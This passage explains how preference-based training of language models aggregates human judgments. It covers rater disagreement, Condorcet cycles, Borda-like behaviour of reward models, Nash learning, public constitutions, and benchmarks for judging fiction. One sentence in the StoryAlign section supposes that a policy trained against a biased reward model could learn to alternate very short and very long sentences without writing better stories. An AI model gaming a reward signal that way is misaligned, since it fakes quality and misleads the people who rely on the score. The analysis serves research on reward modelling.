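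Verdicts are also likely to be stable when one answer is clearly better. Raters should consistently reject a garbled summary, a robot that falls over or a program that visibly crashes. The large gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers in PRISM suggests that many chat comparisons are clear too, at least when the answers come from different models. A 15-point slip would not reverse a 28-point preference. But developers who train a policy usually compare several answers from the same model, and Kirk and colleagues found that participants scored such answers closer together, so a small change in what a rater notices could reverse the verdict. The stability of a task therefore depends partly on the answers being compared. The same request may produce reliable choices between a weak model and a strong one, but nearly random choices between two drafts from the strong one.

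## Political and moral questions: groups rank the answers differently

People who judge political and moral questions carefully and consistently can still disagree about which answer is best, and more time or repeated ratings won't remove this disagreement. A developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine the conflicting rankings, and the training method does this by a rule that the developer may never have chosen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences implies such a collective decision rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, helps identify the rule and its side effects.

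### Three groups and three answers

Suppose a user asks whether their country should send troops to stop a war abroad. Answer A recommends staying out, B recommends sending a small force, and C recommends sending a large one. The raters fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | The less involvement, the better. |
| 2 | B, C, A | The country should help, but at limited cost. |
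| 3 | C, A, B | The country should commit fully or not at all. |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two-thirds of the raters. Together the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, even though every rater has a consistent ranking.

These rates match those of the single rater in the previous section whose ranking kept changing, so the best Bradley-Terry fit again gives all three answers the same score. Raters who chose by coin toss would produce the same scores, so a developer who looks only at the scores can't distinguish a three-way conflict from indifference.

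If the scores are equal, training doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. A model that recommended staying out 70% of the time before training will still do so afterward, even though two-thirds of the raters prefer C to A.

A slight imbalance between the groups can have a large effect. If group 1 grows to 36% of the raters and the other two shrink to 32% each, A scores about 0.05 higher than B. This gap multiplies the odds of A over B by only 1.7 when β, the weight on drift from the starting model, is 0.1, but by about 200 when β is 0.01. If group 2 had grown instead, B would have scored highest.

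### When scores can match the majority

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied when a reward model can capture a group's preferences, meaning that whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the model gives the preferred answer a higher score. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, they prove that, assuming no exact ties, such a reward model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

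If the preferences contain a cycle, no set of scores can match them, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. If there is no cycle, some answer must beat all the rest. We can give that answer the highest score, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining answers. We only need to check for cycles of three, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves.

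The theorem concerns only the order of the scores, but the Bradley-Terry model also constrains the percentages. Suppose group 3 changes its ranking to C, B, A. Now B is preferred to C, C to A, and B to A, each by two-thirds of raters, so the order B, C, A fits all three majorities. But under the Bradley-Terry model, odds of 2 to 1 for B over C and 2 to 1 for C over A imply odds of 4 to 1 for B over A, or 80% instead of 67%. The best fit therefore has the right order but can't match all three percentages. In other cases, shown below, it gets the order wrong too.

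Liu, Long and colleagues also estimate how likely cycles are. In their simplest model, each rater independently picks one of the possible rankings at random, with all rankings equally likely. For at least three raters and n answers, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the answers is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance therefore approaches one very quickly as the number of answers grows. The result also holds when some answers are more popular than others. In that version, each answer has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining answers with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed limits.

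Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences with high probability. This conclusion is too strong for real political opinions. The limits on the weights mean that no single ranking can remain common as the number of answers grows. Real rankings are correlated because people adopt them from parties, churches and newspapers, and if more than half of the raters share a ranking, there can be no cycle. The limits also put more and more answers in the same range of popularity, so many pairs are nearly tied and a few raters' chance choices can complete a cycle. Even a cycle among ten rewordings of the same opinion would count as a failure, though it would matter little in practice.

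Many political questions also have a structure that prevents cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if the options lie on a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. In the troops example, groups 1 and 2 have such opinions, called single-peaked, on the line from no troops to many, but group 3 likes both ends better than the middle. When group 3 changed its ranking to C, B, A, all the rankings became single-peaked and the cycle disappeared. Cycles are harder to rule out when answers differ in several ways at once. Two answers about abortion, for example, may differ in their conclusion, their view of the law and their tone towards the other side.

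### How often cycles occur

Liu, Long and colleagues cite one real case, a cycle in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found in a 2001 study. In a 2014 review of earlier studies, Adrian van Deemen counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or about 9%. That rate may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write about elections with cycles.

The best measurements for preference data of the kind used in training come from Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*. They had five professional designers rank four AI-generated graphic designs for each prompt, and checked whether the majority preferences contained a cycle. For comparison, they drew random panels of the same size from three older datasets.

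| What people ranked | Panels with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Image quality | 6.0% |
| Graphic design, depending on the criterion | 6.2–15.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Cycles were less common than chance in every case, but not rare. Small panels produce some cycles by accident, so the rates in whole populations could be lower. But a developer's raters can choose between many more than four answers, which gives cycles more chances to appear. None of these datasets concerns politics or morality, and experiments on training methods don't fill that gap. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests models designed to learn cyclic preferences, but it uses cycles that the researchers constructed from ratings on several criteria.

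An absence of cycles shows that some ranking is consistent with the majority preferences, but not that raters share a standard. If a population is split into two opposing camps, and everyone within a camp ranks the options the same way, the larger camp wins every comparison and no cycle occurs. Zhu and colleagues take the low rates of cycles as evidence that their designers do not belong to rival factions, but rival factions could also produce low rates.

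### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

A reward model usually receives the prompt and the answer but no information about who compared the answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's identity and values, and the criterion the rater was applying at the time.

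They prove that when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to pooled comparisons, it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. In this setting,

Borda count of an answer = average, over the answers it is compared with, of the share of raters who prefer it

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers by their average win rate. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can reduce the loss, so the answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted average rises with the score, so an answer with a higher actual average must have a higher score.

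The Borda count can override a clear majority, for example when 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Answer A is the first choice of 60% of raters, but B has the higher Borda count because all raters prefer B to C. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score about 0.3 higher than A's. It predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% actually do. If β is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the trained policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

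This result can be defended because nobody ranks B last, while 40% of raters rank A last, so B may be the better compromise. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count rewards broadly acceptable answers and penalises polarising ones, and critics object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Developers have to choose between these views, and those who use the standard loss function make the choice without discussing it.

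The winner also depends on which other answers raters saw. Without C, raters compare only A and B, and A wins. Language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different forms, and each form counts as a separate answer, so the starting model's repetition can help or hurt an answer's ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer must first define how similar two answers have to be to count as near-duplicates.

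Many developers combine several raters' choices into one majority label, which changes the voting rule again. The reward model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule). In the 60:40 example, A beats both rivals and comes first, so a step that looks like data cleaning can reverse the result.

Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences. This incentive is more likely to matter for political questions, where raters may care about the outcome, than for summaries of strangers' posts.

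The Borda result assumes plenty of comparisons and that each answer's score can be adjusted separately. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple reward models can then score one answer below another that every rater considers worse.

### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Pooling comparisons can hurt a minority because comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal programme for low-income students. For the others, this information could determine whether they can afford college.

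Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 50 points. Including it is worth an average of

0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points per user

But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores that version 1.4 higher. It would learn the same scores if the low-income students gained only a fraction of a point.

Pooling is less harmful when people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores rank answers by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for each answer, with mild conditions on its shape. That assumption is plausible for small differences between summaries, but it fails for an answer that most people mildly dislike and a few people badly need. They also prove that, in general, no method can always recover the order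 of average values from comparisons alone.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value this can cost. They define the distortion of a training method as

distortion = highest average value that any policy could achieve / average value that the trained policy achieves

taken in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and compares answers by a personal Bradley-Terry formula. A number η sets how reliably users pick the answer they value more. When η is 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

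Even unlimited data can't remove the distortion. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With η at 5, the minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks the other answer about 62% of the time. A then wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50%

of its comparisons. The other answers also split evenly among themselves, so no method that sees one comparison per user can tell which answer is special. But A has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08. A method that has to guess among many answers will usually get 0.08, for a distortion of 2.5.

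Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is 2.53 when η is 5 and grows roughly as η/2. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is at least about η for large η, and at most on the order of η². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with η. This happens when raters mostly compare answers with a popular one that the starting model hardly ever writes. The scores fit those comparisons well but may misjudge the answers that the policy can actually choose between.

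These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how much value real systems lose. More informative data would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is evenly split, but two per rater can under some assumptions. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

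### Nash learning and self-play

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid giving each answer a single score. They train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(an answer from π is preferred to an answer from π′)

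This is a game in which two policies compete to write the answer that people prefer. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing its strategy alone. In practice, as in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the starting model. Without the penalty, the solution matches the result of a voting method called maximal lotteries, which picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities.

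In the troops example, a policy that always recommended staying out would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always recommended a large force. Nash learning instead gives each of the three answers a third of the time, because every opponent then wins exactly half of its comparisons. It is also less sensitive to small changes in the population than strong optimisation against a reward model. With groups of 36%, 32% and 32%, Nash learning gives A 36% of the time, B 28% and C 36%, whereas strong optimisation would give A almost every time.

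Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one policy can play both sides of the game. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, a preference model compares each pair, and each answer's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As the policy improves, the answers it has to beat improve too. They also proved that the average of the policies over training approaches the equilibrium.

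They tested this self-play on simulated control tasks, including some where they combined groups with conflicting goals to produce preference cycles. Self-play found the mixed solution, while training with a reward model always settled on a single behaviour. Munos and colleagues tested their method on summaries, with a language model as the judge, and say they did not intend the experiments to show that it was better than RLHF. Neither team tested its method on political questions.

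Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per user, and that this guarantee still holds when drift is limited. But Nash learning does not protect minorities in general. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties or a drift penalty, it mixes answers only if no single answer beats all the others. Two-sided conflicts are common in politics, and in these one answer does beat the other. If 51% of raters prefer one position on capital punishment and 49% prefer the opposite, Nash learning without a drift penalty gives the majority's answer every time.

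Even when the method mixes answers, it can't determine whether mixing is appropriate. A user who asked about the war twice could receive opposite recommendations. Such variation might be acceptable for story ideas but is strange for advice. The method also judges answers by their average win rate. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) points out that an answer some people strongly prefer and others strongly reject can look the same as one that is broadly acceptable. The paper proposes rewarding policies for avoiding bad outcomes as well as for a high average, but then the developer has to choose which outcomes to guard against and how strongly.

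Sometimes a better answer can resolve the conflict. Suppose the assistant can also write answer D, a fair account of the case for each option, and every group ranks it second. D then wins two-thirds of comparisons against each of A, B and C, and both Nash learning and RLHF would choose it. In the Bradley-Terry fit, D scores about 0.7 higher than the others, which at a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds against each of them by about 1,000. The cycle among A, B and C remains but no longer affects the outcome. This depends on the groups liking D, and people who think one side is plainly right may see a balanced account as evasive or even wrong.

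### Asking the public for rules

A developer can ask people how an assistant should behave, instead of having them vote on individual answers, and train it to follow the resulting rules. The usual method is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and these comparisons replace some of the human ones in training.

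Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could write such a list. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues report that about 1,000 Americans proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. Participants agreed on most of the proposals, although Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. About half of the ideas in the public's final list matched Anthropic's own constitution, and the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

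The organisers still had to choose a voting rule. They favoured statements with high "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement. Suppose one rule has the support of 60% of each group, while another has the support of 95% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the groups are equal in size, the second rule has more supporters overall (62.5% compared with 60%). But the first has the higher group-aware consensus:

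0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285

This guards against one group outvoting the other, but it also tends to leave out exactly those questions on which the groups disagree.

The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the one trained on Anthropic's and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer. These results show that developers can train a model on public input without making it less capable, but not whether the participants would have approved of its answers on the issues that divided them.

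In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank answers to prompts where people's values differ. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI proposed changes, then decided which to adopt and which to set aside.

Both projects depend on which answers people see, since a comparison between two cautious answers can't show whether raters would prefer a blunt one. For Community Alignment, a dataset released in 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. Sampling more answers from the same model did little to help, because the answers tended to express similar values. The team therefore had a model write deliberately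 varied answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons. In the troops example, this would mean asking people to choose among A, B and C rather than among three versions of B. Showing people a wider range of answers makes it easier to see where they disagree, but the developer still needs a rule for resolving the disagreement.

Halpern and colleagues list systems that leave the disagreement unresolved by showing several answers side by side, writing a statement that all the groups can accept, or following each user's stated preference. Following each user's preference would satisfy all three groups in the troops example, but Halpern and colleagues warn that it could reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see.

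### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, most of which a choice between two answers doesn't record. The recorded choice is the same whether someone prefers answer A because it is more honest or because it flatters their side. Some values may also have no common scale, so a person can't say how much liberty is worth a given amount of safety. A single score would then represent a trade-off the person has never made.

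They propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those norms. We already judge many human roles this way. We expect a reference librarian who is asked about a war to find reliable sources, represent the main positions fairly and let the reader decide, rather than recommend whatever most library users believe. People who would never agree on whether to send troops might agree that a librarian should answer this way.

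Raters then have to judge whether an answer describes each position in a way its supporters would accept. That question comes closer to having a shared standard than the question of which answer is right about the war, which has none in the example. Supporters of each position can check the description of their own side, and raters can compare factual claims with the evidence. The broad agreement on most statements in the Polis exercise also suggests that people disagree less about how an assistant should behave than about politics itself.

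Someone must still choose the norms. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution itself comes from combining people's preferences about principles, and that somebody must use judgement when those principles conflict. For example, a rule to be impartial conflicts with a rule to be accurate whenever one side relies on a false claim. A rule to "represent the main positions" leaves open which positions count as main ones, and a group that is left out will not regard the answer as neutral. Even withholding a recommendation means taking a stand, since most people would not want a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong.

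Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate part of this reply by requiring norms that the people affected could agree to, instead of leaving the norms to the developer. But they would need a procedure for reaching agreement, and any procedure must specify who takes part and what happens when agreement fails. Written norms have the advantage of making these decisions visible. Someone who objects to a published rule on political answers can quote it and argue for a different one, which is much harder to do with a score gap of 0.3 from an undisclosed Borda count.

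## Fiction and poetry: quality is a matter of taste

A poem about a grandmother's old refrigerator has few facts to get wrong and, unlike an answer about a war, no opposing sides whose supporters can check that it describes their position fairly. Raters can still reject a poem that is ungrammatical or ignores the request, so a reward model that does well on creative writing may have learned what people like or only how to spot mistakes. Researchers have tried to separate the two by removing the mistakes and testing whether any shared standard remains.

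### Pairs without obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test built from 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The writing requests covered 51 kinds of writing, including poems, fantasy stories, scripts, jokes and advertisements. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every request, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

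Eleven raters then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A score of 1 meant formulaic, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The raters had eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements on practice texts. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three raters favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

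These rules remove most of the pairs on which raters' tastes differ. The agreement rule removes few pairs on its own, because if three raters each have a preference, two of them must agree. But if the one-point gap is between average scores, a pair with a two-to-one split stays in only when the majority has a strong preference. If one rater favours text B by a point, the other two have to favour text A by at least two points on average. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognise the better text when trained raters see a clear difference, but doesn't measure how often they see one.

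The table shows how often three types of judge picked the text that the raters preferred. Standard reward models give each text a single score. Generative reward models are language models trained to name the better of two texts, usually after writing out their reasoning. The LLM judges are general-purpose models with no special training for the task.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% |
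| Generative: RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| Generative: RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Generative: RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Fourteen LLM judges | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% |

The standard reward models averaged 52.7% and the LLM judges 53.9%; guessing would give 50%. Ying and colleagues conclude that standard preference training mostly teaches models to detect errors. The averages support this, but one standard model reached 62.6% on the English pairs, which is far too high to be luck with 1,200 pairs. Two other standard models have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight groups of genres. This looks like a copying error, so the 52.7% average is approximate.

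In their abstract, Ying and colleagues give 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models in general, but this is the best English result of one model. The six results for the three generative models range from 50.3% to 81.8% and average about 65%. Another generative model of the same size was close to chance, which weakens their suggestion that a good judge of writing has to reason in words first. LLM judges that reason before answering also did no better than other LLM judges.

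They also report that accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one-eleventh, so it probably contains only about eleven pairs, and random guessing would produce a score at least that far from 50% about once in 15 tries. The results for English scripts are harder to attribute to chance. Thirteen of the fourteen LLM judges scored below 50%, and some scored below 20%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models seem to share a standard close to the opposite of the raters'.

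The pairs are also less closely matched for length than the description suggests. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, though the medians were closer (962 and 792). A judge that simply favoured longer texts would have benefited from this difference.

### Votes from readers

On one Reddit forum, people reply to story prompts with short stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) treated the story with more votes as the better one. A story posted earlier has longer to collect votes, whatever its quality, so the paper used only pairs in which the later story had won. It also required a clear difference in votes, and discarded pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Without the timing rule, accuracy levelled off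 at about 65%, even with nine times as many training pairs.

The best models trained on these votes, one standard and one generative, picked the winner 78% of the time. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73% of the time. Having the generative model write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy to 72%, the opposite of what Ying and colleagues' conclusion would predict. But in *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached 80.7% on the same test with a model that first lists criteria for each request, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story. Whether writing before choosing helps a judge seems to depend on what it writes and how developers trained it.

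Fein and colleagues then tested their standard reward model on new stories. Two OpenAI models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the reward model's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt. Even between these extremes, readers had only a modest preference, choosing the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%.

One reason for the drop from 78% is that votes combine many people's choices, and a combined total, like a majority label, is easier to predict than one person's choice. The new stories also came from two closely related models, so they probably differed less than stories by different Reddit users.

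The votes also reflect one community's taste. In the 50 pairs the researchers read, the winning stories often had a surprising twist or a good joke, while the losing ones were often dry or confusing. Grammatical errors rarely decided the result. A quiet story with no twist might do badly on the forum but well in a literary magazine.

### The best of four stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, asked models to pick the best of four stories, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored highest among existing models, at 66.3%. Reward models in common use scored between 14.9% and 49.7%. A model the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0%.

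This test only partly measures readers' taste. In 509 of the 1,133 sets of stories, a person wrote the correct answer and language models wrote the other three stories. Raters confirmed that the human story was the best, and the researchers dropped 91 sets in which the raters were unsure. In most of the other 624 sets, four language models agreed closely on a ranking and people only checked it. If the people couldn't decide, the researchers kept the models' ranking.

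Existing reward models did much worse on the sets with a human story, because they tended to favour AI writing. A model could correct this by learning to recognise human prose, whether or not it is good. Xia and colleagues' first reward model learned from pairs in which a human story beat an AI story, and it scored below 30% on the test, probably because surface differences were enough to tell the training pairs apart. They then made the pairs harder to separate, for example by having a language model spoil the ending of a human story. Even so, the stories their best model picked varied more in sentence length than the correct answers did, so the model may treat varied sentence length as a sign of quality. A policy trained against it could learn to alternate very short and very long sentences without telling a better story.

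### Training a storyteller

An imperfect judge of stories can still improve a policy. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Alibaba to continue a story, given character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next.

The team began with more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared. The screenwriters had not recorded their reasons, so the team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair. They kept the roughly 1,400 analyses that matched the screenwriter's verdict regardless of which story was presented first, and trained a generative reward model to imitate them. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts on the remaining pairs and on new pairs for which several language models had picked the same story.

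The resulting model agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then used it to train the storyteller and asked people to compare the stories on 300 new prompts.

| The trained storyteller compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
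| A version trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The reward model disagreed with the screenwriters on almost a third of the pairs, yet training against it produced stories that people clearly preferred. We would expect this if many of its errors were random and cancelled out over many stories. The task also helped, because a continuation can contradict a character profile or skip an event in the outline, and readers with very different tastes would count either as a fault. Some of the improvement may therefore be in following the brief rather than in creativity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model reflects the preferences of its particular annotators.

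### Expert and general readers

The fiction a fine-tuned model writes could depend on who annotated its preference data. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared human and AI excerpts written in the style of the same well-known authors. The human writers had postgraduate training in creative writing. When the AI excerpts came from prompting alone, expert readers preferred the human writing in 82.7% of 150 comparisons. General readers preferred it 38.7 points less often, or about 44% of the time, so they slightly favored the AI writing.

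When the researchers fine-tuned the model on each author's works, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, and the gap between the groups shrank to 6.7 points. That analysis used the majority verdict on each pair and found no significant difference between the groups. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) modelled individual readers' choices and found that a difference remained. It estimated that expert readers had a 58% chance of preferring the fine-tuned AI's writing, compared with 70% for general readers. The readers didn't know which excerpts came from a model, so the experts had apparently objected to habits of AI prose that fine-tuning could remove, not to AI authorship itself.

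In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested readers who were not experts in poetry on poems by ChatGPT and by ten famous poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and found a similar taste. The readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or an AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers sometimes mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence.

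The mix of raters can therefore decide which style a model learns. As a rough illustration, suppose each expert has an 83% chance of preferring human-style prose and each general reader a 44% chance. The two styles tie when about 15% of the comparisons come from experts. The reward model scores the human style higher if the experts' share is above that, and the AI style higher if it is below. Strong optimisation could then make the policy write almost entirely in the higher-scoring style, even if its lead is small.

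Hiring only experts would be right if general readers were missing something that they would recognise with more time or guidance. A reader who takes a difficult poem for nonsense may change their mind after an explanation, which would mean they couldn't judge its quality before. But a reader who understands the difficult poem and still prefers a simpler one has made no mistake. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poems and prose. A reward model could learn a standard from such agreement, but that standard may not suit a parent who wants a bedtime story. The developer therefore has to decide who the stories are for before choosing who should judge them.

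Experts have also read more, so they are more likely to notice that an idea is stale. A rater who compares two stories can't see that the better one resembles many others the model has written.

### Rivers of time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of repetition. They sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

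Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models from Alibaba both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed a large group in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

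Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this evidence. They labelled the metaphors for time in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives, instead of two groups. About 90% of the answers used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used dozens of rarer comparisons. This corrects the description more than it eases the worry, since most answers still used the same image. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

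Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity between answers to the same request with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original experiments. Some excess similarity therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

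Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. "Time is a river" is an ancient human metaphor, so many people might use it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests, but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

They also object to the conclusion that developers need to change how they train models, because rewording the request increased variety. One new prompt, which began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés", more than tripled a measure of how many directions the embeddings spread in. Under the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But more of the answers could not be classified, and the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers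 didn't test whether the metaphors were good. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the passages they quote. Jiang and colleagues now call the unrelated answers only a reference for the scale, and describe training as one part of the solution.

### When many answers are equally good

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested whether automatic judges recognise that different answers can be equally good. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers, and each pair in a separate set of comparisons received 25 verdicts. Scores from reward models and LLM judges followed the average human rating less closely among answers that people rated about the same, and among answers they disagreed about.

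Part of this drop is a statistical effect. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same spread as the quality. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the model's errors are no larger. The errors still matter in training, because when answers differ little in quality, the errors determine which one scores highest.

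Suppose a user asks for a short story and ten kinds of story would be equally good. The starting model writes each kind 10% of the time. One kind scores 0.2 higher than the other nine, either by accident or because 55% of raters slightly prefer it. If training reaches the exact solution, the favoured kind's share depends on β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| β | Share of stories of the favoured kind |
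|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.02 | more than 99.9% |

The objective doesn't reward variety. It averages the scores of individual stories, so a policy that always writes the favoured kind gets the highest average score, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages this. Nash learning can mix answers when none beats all the others, but it would not help here if 55% of raters prefer the favoured kind to each alternative. Exact ties wouldn't add variety either, because equal scores leave the starting model's mix of stories unchanged.

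Experiments on creative writing show the same tendency. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used reward models with and without written reasoning to train policies on creative writing, and in both cases the stories converged in style. A model trained on Reddit votes scored the stories' quality, so the experiments don't show whether readers liked them less.

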